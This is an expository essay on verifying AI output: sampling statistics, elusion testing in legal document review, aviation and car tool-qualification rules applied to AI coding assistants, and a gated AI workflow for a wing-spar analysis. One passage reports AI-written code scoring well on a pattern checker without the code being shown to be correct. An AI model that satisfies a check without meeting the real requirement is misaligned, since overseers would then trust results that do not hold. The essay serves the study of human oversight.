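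If one error costs £1 million, gathering enough evidence to justify ending the checks costs about £3 million, whatever the price of each check. At £2 per check, that is 1.5 million checks, and the institution would recover the money only by producing more than 1.5 million further outputs and leaving them unchecked. For most important tasks, it will be cheaper to keep checking everything. Sampling becomes more expensive as the stakes rise, so tiers based on the price of one check would put some important tasks in the wrong tier.

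### Sampling the documents that AI discards

Lawyers have sampled machine output for more than a decade. In US civil cases, each side must hand over the documents that respond to the other side's requests, and a large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of them. In 2012 a federal court first approved technology-assisted review, in which software helps sort the documents. Older tools learn from examples that lawyers have labelled, while generative AI tools classify each document according to written instructions.

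Lawyers use three measures of how well a review worked:

- recall: the share of all responsive documents that the review found
- precision: the share of the selected documents that are in fact responsive
- elusion: the share of the discarded documents that are responsive

People measure elusion by reading a random sample of the discard pile. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no amount of checking the selected documents can put a useful limit on how many relevant ones the review missed. It also shows that the required sample grows in proportion to the size of the discard pile divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. If the pile holds 100,000 documents and the sample contains no relevant ones, ruling out 100 missed documents with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 3,000. Ruling out ten takes about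 26,000, and ruling out one takes 95,000.

In July 2026 a federal court in California entered a demanding protocol for AI review in *James v. Cerebras*, in which authors accuse Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, of training language models on pirated books. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that a party using AI to discard documents must sample the discards at a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of ±2 percentage points. Under the order, as quoted in Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery*, elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) "shall not exceed 3%". Whereas a factory would automatically reject a batch that exceeded its limit, the parties here must confer and take corrective measures, as Twigger explains in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*.

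For these terms, the usual sample-size formula, which allows for the worst case, gives a sample of about 2,400 documents. A margin of ±5 points, which Twigger describes as common for older tools, would need only 385. The same judge had already dealt with a similar dispute in a 2024 case against OpenAI. According to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and ±2 points, while OpenAI wanted 95% and ±5. The plaintiffs' terms would require about 3,400 documents, almost nine times as many as OpenAI's.

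In *Cerebras*, the two sides agreed to their terms voluntarily. Without such an agreement, the side that discards the documents may be the only one to see how well the AI did. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes an antitrust case in which LinkedIn let a generative AI tool make the final decision on whether each of 204,444 documents was responsive. People checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, but on 30 June 2026 the judge refused because they had not identified a specific defect in what LinkedIn had produced, even though only LinkedIn had the data needed to calculate elusion.

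Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends the ruling, arguing that generative AI should face the same rules as older software. That is consistent, but it leaves LinkedIn with an incentive to sample too little, because LinkedIn pays for the sampling while the plaintiffs bear most of the loss if the sample is too small. LinkedIn's lawyers have a legal duty to make a reasonable inquiry, which limits how careless they can be.

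Other cases have gone differently. Two days after the LinkedIn ruling, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive, according to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026). In a discrimination case against Tesla, the parties committed to trying to agree on a "statistically sound methodology" for measuring recall if AI replaced lawyers' review. The clause, quoted in TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), sets no sample size.

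The check can take little time relative to the size of the batch. A case study on Conventus Law, a legal news site, describes a contract dispute in which generative AI reviewed 197,010 documents. Two lawyers read a random sample of 1,000 before the full run, and the whole validation took 18 hours, or about a third of a second for each document in the full set.

### An elusion test that found nothing wrong

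In June 2026 Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. One used a generative AI tool and took 18 hours of lawyers' time. The other used an older machine-learning tool and 24 human reviewers, who worked for 1,123 hours. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as responsive. The AI review had found 64 of those (88%) and the other review 47 (64%). Keeling's summary on Conventus Law gives elusion rates of 1% for the AI review and 3% for the other.

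The human-led review missed more than a third of the responsive documents, yet its elusion rate of 3% would just have met the limit in *Cerebras*. The rate was low because only about 7% of the documents were responsive. Elusion is even less informative when relevant documents are rarer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant. A review that discards relevant documents amounting to 0.5% of the collection has lost half of them. The *Cerebras* protocol reduces this problem by requiring the parties to report recall as well.

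Recall is harder to measure precisely because the estimate depends on only the 73 responsive documents out of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals are 78% to 94% for the AI and 52% to 75% for the other review.

The human-led review's own elusion test implied that the review had found 100% of the responsive documents. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the test could not detect responsive documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes the same weakness in other reviews, where people often sample only the documents that no human has read. The remedy is to also sample the documents that reviewers have coded.

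*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) calculates that the software sent the reviewers 97% of the documents the expert considered responsive, and that the reviewers then rejected about a third of them. If the same reviewers had had the final say over the generative AI's selections, its recall would have fallen from 88% to 59.5%. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the generative tool was no better than the older one. They developed some of the older methods themselves. The 97% is also less impressive than it looks, because the software sent the reviewers 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Still, their analysis shows that much of the gap between the two reviews came from the reviewers rather than the software.

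The expert may have made mistakes too. He changed his mind about ten of 151 documents he had marked non-responsive after he was shown the AI's reasoning on them. If he was right to change his mind, he had missed at least 12% of the responsive documents in his first reading. Cameron points out that the AI may have persuaded him wrongly, since no second expert judged who was right.

Such disagreement is normal. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both readers call responsive by the number that at least one calls responsive. The ratio was 0.32 for the expert and the reviewers. In earlier studies it ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 for different professionals, and from 0.60 to 0.81 for one expert judging the same documents twice. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not this disagreement, so whether a review meets a 3% limit can depend on who reads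 the sample.

### When a sample misleads

A sample can also mislead when everyone agrees on what an error is. Suppose a batch contains 950 summaries in English, all correct, and 50 in Welsh, ten of them wrong. The overall error rate is 1%, so the plan with 50 checks would accept the batch about 91% of the time, even though one Welsh summary in five is wrong. A random sample of 50 would typically include only two or three Welsh summaries. The usual remedy, stratified sampling, is to divide the batch into groups likely to have different error rates and sample each one separately. To estimate the overall error rate, the checker then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the batch.

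The contract dispute shows how easily a random sample can miss a small group of documents. One of the ten issues in that case accounted for 0.36% of the 32,172 documents selected, or about 116 documents. A random sample of 1,000 from the full 197,010 would more likely than not have contained none of them. So while the team was refining the AI's instructions, it also drew documents from different clusters and for each search term.

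When errors share a cause, similar outputs are not independent evidence about what the AI will do next. Suppose an AI fills in letters from 30 templates, and a faulty template makes every letter based on it wrong. A checker who reads 100 letters from each template, 3,000 in all, and finds no errors might conclude from the rule of three that the error rate is below 0.1%. But as evidence about templates the AI has yet to use, this is only 30 independent checks, which put the limit at about 10%. Random draws from a finished batch still give a fair estimate for that batch.

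An update to the model can make the old sample irrelevant, because a different process now produces the output. Twigger notes that AI tools may change from one day to the next and asks whether lawyers using them under the *Cerebras* protocol have to document each new version. The protocol requires them to disclose the model's version and to report any change to its instructions within three business days. Disclosure doesn't show whether the new version works, so someone has to check a fresh sample. A tool that had qualified for lighter inspection should return to normal inspection until it has a new record.

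Changing the instructions has the same effect, even when the change is meant to fix errors found in the sample. If the lawyer corrects the instructions and then tests the AI on the same documents, the result will make the AI look more accurate than it is. The contract case study therefore recommends drawing a new sample after any such change. Similarly, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees hold only if people choose the selection method and the audit rule before they see the audit results.

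Rare but very costly errors are the hardest to deal with. If one output in 10,000 would do £1 million of harm, the average cost is £100 per output, but a random sample of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of including it. Factory inspectors partly address this by classing defects as critical, major or minor and setting a stricter limit for critical ones. An institution can check every AI output in a dangerous category, such as letters that mention eviction, and sample the rest. This saves work only if the sorting is reliable. If even one dangerous letter among the outputs that seemed harmless would be too many, somebody has to read almost all of those outputs.

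## Software tools for aircraft and cars: trust depends first on whether output is checked

Makers of aircraft and cars also have to guard against rare but very serious errors, and they use software tools to produce much of their own software. A compiler, for example, translates engineers' code into instructions for a processor, so one fault in the compiler could affect every vehicle that runs those instructions. Both industries have had detailed rules on such tools for more than a decade. Under both sets of rules, engineers first establish whether anybody checks the tool's output.

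### Aviation: five qualification levels

Airborne software usually follows DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Its companion, DO-330, covers software tools. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts both as one way to meet its airworthiness rules.

Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that engineers can rely on it for a particular task on a particular aircraft system. According to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software user group, a tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output independently of the tool and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires. Aerospace projects don't usually qualify their compilers, because testing the finished software also tests the compiler's output.

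Checking a tool's output can replace trust in the tool because most tool failures do no harm. In *Dissimilar tools*, the consultant Frédéric Pothon (2015) notes that if a code generator crashes, there is no software to install, and if it writes code with a syntax error, the compiler rejects it. A failure affects safety only when it makes the software behave wrongly and no later step detects the error.

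When nobody verifies the output, DO-178C classifies the tool by three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the team uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other process.
- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, but the team relies on it only for the check it performs.

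A code generator meets criterion 1, and a program that checks code against the house style meets criterion 3. A tool that looks for arithmetic overflows meets criterion 2 if the team cites its clean result as a reason to skip some tests. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that DO-178C relies on several layers of verification. A criterion 2 tool replaces another layer in addition to its own.

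The criterion then combines with the software's level, which depends on how bad a failure could be. It runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. The result is a tool qualification level (TQL), shown here as Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools, reproduces it:

| Tool whose output nobody verifies | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
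| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. Most tools are TQL-5, and their users don't have to show how the tools were built. For tools that write software, the number of objectives depends heavily on how important that software is. But a criterion 3 tool, such as a style checker, has to meet the same 14 objectives whether the code it checks flies the aircraft or does something minor.

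### Cars: three confidence levels

The corresponding rule for cars is in part 8, clause 11 of ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The 2018 edition still applies, and Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) lists the next edition for publication in the second quarter of 2028.

Engineers first rate the tool impact (TI). It is TI2 if a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one there, and TI1 if not. They then rate tool error detection (TD), their confidence that the process would prevent or catch the tool's error, as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or low (TD3). The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool's TCL number is the same as its TD number.

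A tool rated TCL1 requires no qualification because either it cannot affect safety or somebody will very probably catch its errors. The rating means only that the project doesn't have to depend on the tool, not that the tool is good, so the same tool can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* warns buyers about vendors who advertise that a product has "achieved" a confidence level.

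Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification*, an assessment of the company's own testing software, bases its ratings of possible errors on whether someone would notice them. One use of the software is to compare the behaviour of a design with that of the finished code. If the software wrongly reports a difference, an engineer will investigate and find none, so the company rates this error TD1. If it overlooks a real difference, nobody has a reason to look, so the company rates that error TD3 and this use of the software TCL3.

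The car's safety level affects how a tool must be qualified only at TCL2 and TCL3. ISO 26262 grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the mildest, to D. It offers four ways to qualify a tool: a record of past use, an evaluation of how the vendor developed it, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. According to TASKING, which sells compilers, the standard highly recommends past use or an evaluation of the development process for TCL3 tools at ASIL A and B. At ASIL C and D, it prefers validation or development under a safety standard. For TCL2 tools, it prefers validation only at ASIL D.

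The car rule gives credit for partial checking, since a check that gives medium confidence of catching a tool's errors lowers the tool from TCL3 to TCL2. In aviation, verifying a tool's output can remove the need to qualify the tool, but the TQL table has no intermediate grade for a tool whose errors someone will probably catch.

Companies can therefore save money by adding checks. In *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues examined 37 tools that a company used to develop car software. With the existing checks, 11 would have needed qualification. After the team added more checks, mostly quick ones such as having someone inspect a log of the commands sent to a compiler, only one tool still needed it.

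The analysis took an average of two days per tool. Slotosch and colleagues compare it, for 25 of the tools, with a standard classification that took an hour but would have left 12 tools to qualify. At an assumed ten days each, those qualifications would have taken 120 days. Analysing all 25 tools and qualifying one took 60 days. The comparison leaves out the time people spend on the added checks in every later project. Some of the paper's authors also work for Validas, which sells software for this analysis. Even so, checking a log file for a few minutes clearly takes less time than ten days of qualification, unless the check has to be repeated very often.

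### One AI assistant under both rules

Suppose an AI coding assistant writes an engine controller function that must reject speed readings above 6,000 revolutions per minute, but mistakenly sets the limit to 60,000. The code compiles and looks normal.

In an aircraft, the assistant's output becomes part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 applies. If engineers verify the code against its requirements, a test with a reading of 6,001 exposes the mistake, and the assistant needs no qualification. If they install it unverified, the assistant must be qualified at TQL-1 for level A software and at TQL-4 for level D.

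In a car, the mistake could affect safety, so the assistant is TI2. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2016), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, classifies a conventional code generator, and the same reasoning fits an AI. If tests, reviews and static analysis (software that examines code without running it) fully verify the output, the generator is TD1 and therefore TCL1. With no checks, it is TD3 and TCL3.

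| Where the assistant's code goes | Engineers verify all of it | Nobody verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, level A | no qualification | TQL-1 |
| Aircraft, level D | no qualification | TQL-4 |
| Car, ASIL D | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, preferably validation or development under a safety standard |
| Car, ASIL A | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, preferably past use or an evaluation of the development process |

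Engineers have to trust the assistant only if its output isn't checked, and how much proof they need before trusting it depends mostly on how important the code is. Neither rule bans an unqualified AI from writing even the most critical code, though a system that permitted AI use according to importance might well do so.

The verification has to be independent of the assistant. If the same assistant wrote the test, it could repeat the wrong limit there, and the test would pass when the function accepts 59,000. A tester who works from the original requirement would not carry over the assistant's error.

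Qualifying the assistant at TQL-1 looks close to impossible for now. At that level, somebody has to write requirements for all the tool's functions and show that its design and code meet them. This seems infeasible for a language model that will answer almost any request. Qualification also applies to a particular version. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors by mathematical proof, notes that each release that changes the program's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

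Qualifying a conventional code generator can still be cheaper overall, because a team pays a large sum once and then saves work on every output. If qualifying a tool costs £200,000 and saves £100 of checking per function, it pays for itself after 2,000 functions. An AI model that its maker replaces every few months would have to generate those 2,000 functions before the next version arrives. Pothon adds that a team may be able to cut back its testing if its generator is suitably qualified, but may not if it verifies the output of an unqualified one instead.

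Neither rule accounts for how often a tool errs once engineers verify its output. If a check catches 99% of errors, a compiler that errs once in 10,000 outputs leaves one error per million outputs, but an assistant that errs in 5% of outputs leaves 500. The comparison is slightly unfair because the assistant does a programmer's job, and the industry designed these checks to catch programmers' mistakes. If the assistant errs no more often than a programmer, and its errors are no harder to spot, the same checks should be enough, but someone would have to measure both. Siemens also calls the detection rating subjective, so two engineers might disagree about whether a given set of checks should be rated TD1.

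### Importance makes the check more expensive

The entries marked "no qualification" in the table involve very different work. DO-178C sets objectives for each software level, and EASA expects the applicant to satisfy all of them.

The amount of testing required grows from level D to level A. Suppose a line of code deploys an aircraft's speed brakes if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has armed the brakes or the engines are in reverse. At level D, nobody has to measure which parts of the code the tests reach. At level C, the tests have to run every statement, which here takes one test in which the brakes deploy. At level B, they also have to cover both outcomes of the decision, which takes two tests. At level A, they also have to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four. A decision with ten conditions would need at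 least 11. At the higher levels, someone other than the author also has to do more of the checks.

The same pattern holds for cars. LDRA's *ISO 26262*, a guide from a maker of testing tools, explains that the standard of that name lists verification methods by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and that an ASIL D system such as automatic braking takes significantly more work than an ASIL A one.

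Regulators have in effect made the check cost c rise with the failure cost L, because they demand a higher detection rate d for critical software, which raises c. A tier based on check cost would therefore tend to restrict much the same software as a tier based on importance. Some checks on critical software are cheap, but these usually cover one property, such as coding style, and the full set is seldom cheap. Ordinary software teams have no regulator to decide how much they must check.

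But the expense of checking doesn't necessarily count against AI, because a manufacturer has to verify critical code whoever wrote it. Using the assistant adds to that expense only if its code takes longer to verify or fails more often. For the same reason, the assistant can save only the cost of writing the code.

### Trusting the checker instead

A team can reduce that work by automating part of the verification, but then it has to trust the checker. DO-330 allows a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. In one arrangement that Pothon describes, an unqualified generator writes the code for the aircraft, a separately developed generator writes a second version, and a third program compares the two. Only the second generator and the comparison program need qualification, at TQL-5. For level A software, the team would have to meet 14 objectives instead of the 76 for a single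 trusted generator. Mathematicians who use Lean similarly trust a small kernel and not the AI that wrote the proof.

Unlike Lean's kernel, the comparison covers only some of what engineers need to know. It doesn't show whether the code runs fast enough or uses too much memory, for example, so people have to verify those separately. According to Pothon, the approach has worked for generators of simple output such as configuration data, whose full contents engineers can specify in advance. More complex code still needs manual review. Certification authorities may also differ on how much credit to give for a second tool.

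The two tools must be unlikely to make the same mistake. Pothon rules out shared code libraries and doubts that two tools written in the same language are always different enough. ZVEI also gives a pair of independent code generators the top detection rating because it considers them unlikely to fail in the same way. This is much less certain for two language models trained on similar data.

Under the aviation rule, a program used to build or test a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must also be qualified unless someone verifies the program's output, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. An AI that helped write a trusted checker would therefore need to be qualified unless someone verified its work.

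### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have so far applied the existing rule to AI tools. In a 2026 paper for a meeting hosted by the UN's civil aviation agency, EASA proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. It also proposes that people who rely on the output without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

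The detailed standards are still being written. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from June, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that the bodies that assess car systems also have no formal criteria for accepting safety evidence written by AI, and recommends that experts review all such evidence.

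Engineers began by running ordinary checks on code written by language models. Kirchner and Knoll's *Generating Automotive Code* (June 2025) described a system in which a model writes car software, static analysis checks it and the model revises it. Umer's *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (June 2025) tested code from several chatbots against MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. None of the chatbots produced compliant code by default, though all those models are now out of date.

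In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) went further by separating the check from the AI that writes the code. Their assistant, built by Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO, has three functions: generate, edit and verify. Many coding assistants decide for themselves when to check their work. With this one, a developer can also run the check directly, at any time and on any code, including code written by people, because a model that has just written something is poorly suited to deciding whether that work needs checking.

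The verify function looks for patterns that AUMOVIO's engineers consider important, such as a missing test for an empty pointer (a reference to a memory location that holds nothing). Zinovyeva and colleagues used the same rules to score 822 functions written by several AI models, and compared them with code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed. These are the average numbers of rule violations per function in two programming languages, C and C++, for three of the models and the engineers:

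| Author of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Every AI model scored better on C code than the engineers whose code is already in production vehicles, but Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the models write better C. Engineers often leave out a test for a null pointer because another part of the program has already ruled the problem out. The checker analyses one function at a time, so it still counts a violation. The models add these tests everywhere, which improves their scores but makes the program larger and its timing harder to analyse. The models also had an advantage because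 their instructions included the rules that the checker applies.

This is a failure of specification fidelity. The check is quick and automatic, but it tests whether code resembles a list of good habits, while the user needs safe code. The researchers didn't test whether any of the functions compiled or met their requirements.

They recommend using the pattern checker as a fast filter before the real verification, and insist that qualified engineers review everything the assistant produces. If AUMOVIO relied on the checker alone, a TD1 rating for the assistant would be hard to defend, and the checker would need qualifying too. In a ZVEI example, a static analysis tool is rated TCL3 because nothing else would catch the errors it misses.

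Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. Zinovyeva and colleagues report that verify was the most-used function, but the evidence is thin. When asked which function they used most, the developers named verify four times and the others three times each, and nobody recorded actual use. Some developers ran verify on existing human-written code, which is more informative because an assistant that only generates code would not have let them do that. Only one of the nine said that the AI's code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time, so they still saw a need to check it despite the good scores.

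*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, covers the use of language models throughout the development of safety-critical systems. Thomas and Wagner classify each use by its potential impact, how much the model does on its own, and how observable its output is. In a German abstract for a longer version of the talk, they call this the IAO taxonomy, after impact, autonomy and observability. Impact corresponds roughly to importance, and observability is closely related to how easily people can check the output. Autonomy matters partly because a model that acts by itself may leave no time for a check.

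Thomas and Wagner also warn that some engineers rely on the model too much, while others reject it without good reason. Too much reliance is a particular problem for a rule that exempts a tool because people verify its output. A reviewer who has come to trust the AI may approve code after a glance, and the project's records would still list that code as verified.

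## A wing-spar analysis sorted by kind of check

An engineering job can include both work that a program can check in seconds and work that only an experienced engineer can judge. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) therefore splits a job into units and decides for each one whether AI takes part and what checks its output must pass. Tan, of Queen's University Belfast, tried this on the structural analysis of a wing spar, the beam that runs along the inside of an aircraft's wing.

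### Five arrangements

Each unit receives one of five arrangements:

- Deterministic gate: AI produces the output, and a program accepts it only if it meets a written condition that somebody with authority has approved.
- Calibrated gate: a program scores the AI's output and accepts it above a threshold, which people have set by comparing scores with trusted judgements on a sample.
- Human judgement: either AI advises and an authorised person does the work, or AI writes a draft and an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects it.
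- Retained tool: an established program goes on doing the work without AI.
- No AI: usually people do the work.

A deterministic gate always gives the same result for the same output. If it never accepts an output that breaks the condition, as with Lean, then every accepted output meets the condition, whatever the AI's error rate. The gate may also reject good outputs, but this only wastes time. Someone still has to show that the gate works and that the condition matches what the engineers need (specification fidelity).

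A calibrated gate suits recurring work that is too much work to check in full. For example, engineers might review a sample of AI summaries of inspection records and set a score above which at most 1% of the accepted summaries are wrong. Tan also requires the gate to accept some minimum share of outputs, because it could otherwise meet the error limit by accepting nothing. By the rule of three, confirming the 1% figure takes about 300 accepted outputs without an error. Each new version of the AI requires recalibration.

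Human judgement provides much weaker assurance, because the records show that an authorised person made the decision and what the AI contributed, but not that the decision was right. Keeping an established tool also doesn't show that the engineers chose a suitable model of the structure, or that anyone has qualified the tool under a standard such as DO-330.

### Choosing an arrangement

Engineers ask five questions about each unit and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

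1. Does an established tool already produce the output, with AI adding nothing worthwhile? If so, keep the tool.
2. Can AI contribute something useful, and do the rules permit it? If not, use no AI.
3. Can an AI's output sensibly become the finished result, and does the organisation permit that? If not, AI may only advise.
4. Is there an approved condition, and a working gate with evidence that it is sound? If so, use the deterministic gate.
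5. Is there an approved condition, and a gate that somebody has calibrated on recurring work? If so, use the calibrated gate.

If neither kind of gate exists, AI may write a draft, but an authorised person has to accept it. Until the evidence that the arrangement requires is in place, the existing process continues without any AI involvement.

None of the questions is directly about how important the unit is or how much effort it takes to check. Importance can still matter through the permissions, for instance if regulations require a named engineer to make a decision. An easy check is not enough to justify using AI. Comparing a calculated stress with a limit is trivial to check, but ordinary software already does it.

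A unit can move to a different arrangement once somebody builds a check for it. Tan first applied the procedure to the records of an April 2026 run of the same analysis and found no gate that qualified. Checks labelled in the records as formal or statistical verification turned out to be people's unrecorded judgements, and none of the 22 items had complete evidence. In that audit, a person had to accept the program that generates the spar's design. Tan then built a gate for the program, much as mySociety did for its list of names.

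### Seventeen units and one gate

The trial used an aluminium spar segment 2.4 metres long. Tan divided its analysis into 17 units and set the criteria before the run.

| Arrangement | Units | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | 1 | writing the design program |
| Retained tool | 6 | dividing the spar into small pieces, preparing the solver's input, solving, extracting results, applying the criteria, putting the numbers in the report |
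| AI drafts, a person rules on it | 4 | dimensions, suitability of the finished geometry, acceptance criteria, report text |
| AI advises, a person decides | 6 | loads, adequacy of the mesh, adequacy of the analysis, interpretation, response to unresolved criteria, final review |

No unit used a calibrated gate, because a one-off analysis has no recurring outputs to sample.

In about 40 seconds, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the design program, which creates a three-dimensional model of the spar. The gate ran the program and measured the resulting shape, for example by counting its faces and testing the position of each hole to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The first program passed all 23 checks, and Tan used it unchanged. If the gate had rejected it, the AI would have had up to two more attempts, after which an engineer would have had to get a program through the same gate.

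One success is weak evidence of how often Claude would pass. There is better evidence that the gate works. Before the trial, Tan gave it 15 damaged versions of a good design, and it rejected all of them, including one with a hole a millimetre out of place and one that printed the correct overall dimensions despite a misplaced hole. However, running unknown code to check it is also risky. The gate monitored the program for forbidden actions such as network access, but Tan did not demonstrate that the code was isolated from the rest of the computer.

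The check was quick to run but took much more work to prepare, because somebody had to specify the shape exactly, write the gate and test it. For a single spar, all that preparation counts as work spent checking one output. Tan claims no saving in time or money because there was no comparable manual run.

### A low stress that did not count as a pass

The analysis software divides the spar into thousands of small pieces, called a mesh, and calculates the stress in each. Engineers repeat the calculation with smaller pieces and trust the result only once it has converged, meaning it has stopped changing much. Tan used three meshes, the finest with 47,046 pieces, and decided beforehand to accept a stress only if it changed by at most 5% between the medium and fine meshes.

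These are the results under the highest load. The flanges are the strips along the top and bottom of the spar, the web is the upright plate between them, and the stiffeners brace the web. The buckling factor is the multiple of the load at which the spar would buckle.

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress (megapascals) | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | 5% |
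| Stiffener stress (megapascals) | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | 5% |
| Web stress (megapascals) | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | 5% |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | 1% |

The flange stress was 53% of the 469 megapascals that the criterion allowed, but it had risen steeply when the mesh became finer, and the results did not show where it would level off. The stress criteria required the stress to have converged as well as to be below the limit, so the software returned "not converged" for all four. Buckling passed because its factor was well above the required 1.5 and had barely changed with the finer mesh.

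Tan was then responsible for the decision, while an AI compiled evidence and proposed findings. Tan recorded the stress question as unresolved, changed neither the design nor the criteria, and deferred a better model to a future run. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the spar is strong enough.

The criterion was part of the problem. Tan had expected unreliable stress peaks at the clamped end of the spar and had excluded that region from the flange figure, but the highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where the load entered. After the verdict, Tan found that the stress in the middle of the flange had changed by only 0.2%. Excluding the loaded end too would have given only weak evidence that the flange was safe, because Tan would have chosen the exclusion after seeing the results. It also would not have changed the result for the stiffeners, whose stress still changed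 by 13% away from their joints with the flanges.

The gap in the criterion led to a human decision instead of a false pass, because the software could not grant a pass without evidence of convergence. Other institutions could also write their checks so that missing evidence never counts as a pass. But the human decision still depends on the judgement of the person making it. Tan devised the framework, approved the criteria and made every judgement in the trial, so no independent engineer reviewed the result. Tan does not claim that the analysis would satisfy a certification authority.

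### Comparing a gated AI with the existing process

For recurring work, Tan derives a condition under which a gated AI does at least as well as the process it replaces. Suppose the gate accepts a share a of the AI's outputs, and the existing process would have erred on a share h of those same jobs. Of the accepted outputs, a share g breaks the approved condition, and a further share s meets the condition but not the real requirement. Switching to the gated AI then raises the share of correct results by at least

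a(h − g − s).

With a sound deterministic gate, g is zero. If the gate accepts 80% of outputs, h is 3% and s is 1%, the share of correct results rises by 0.8 × (3% − 1%), or 1.6 percentage points. But the gate may accept mostly easy jobs. If engineers would have erred on only 0.5% of the jobs it accepts, the switch lowers the share of correct results by 0.4 points, however often engineers err on harder jobs.

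The rejected jobs drop out of the formula because Tan assumes that people handle them as well as they would have without AI. This may be false if an engineer sees the AI's rejected attempt and repeats its mistake. The formula also requires a steady stream of similar jobs, so it doesn't apply to the wing spar. It counts errors without weighing the harm they do, so an AI that passes this test could still be the worse choice if its errors have a higher failure cost L.

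### Why the arrangements have no ranking

Tan refuses to rank the five arrangements, even though the deterministic gate looks like the strongest, because they provide different kinds of assurance. A deterministic gate establishes a fact about each accepted output, a calibrated gate establishes an error rate for a stream of outputs, and human judgement establishes who decided. A perfect test of a narrow condition is also not clearly better than a slightly unreliable test of a broad one. For example, the spar's gate could locate a hole to within a thousandth of a millimetre but could not check whether the hole should be there.

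This is a problem for any scheme of numbered tiers. An institution can rank checks by price, but a cheaper check is not necessarily more or less trustworthy. The institution could compare the arrangements overall using the earlier cost formula, which needs an error rate and a detection rate for each. For human judgement, these rates are unknown unless someone measures them, as lawyers did with the opioid documents, so the arrangements are unranked partly because data is missing.

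Parts of the same job may belong in different tiers. A rule based on importance would probably put the entire spar analysis in its most restricted class, which would keep AI away from a design program that a gate can check. A rule that allowed AI throughout the job because of that gate would let AI decide whether the stresses were acceptable. Classifying each unit separately avoids both mistakes, if somebody divides the job well.

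### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

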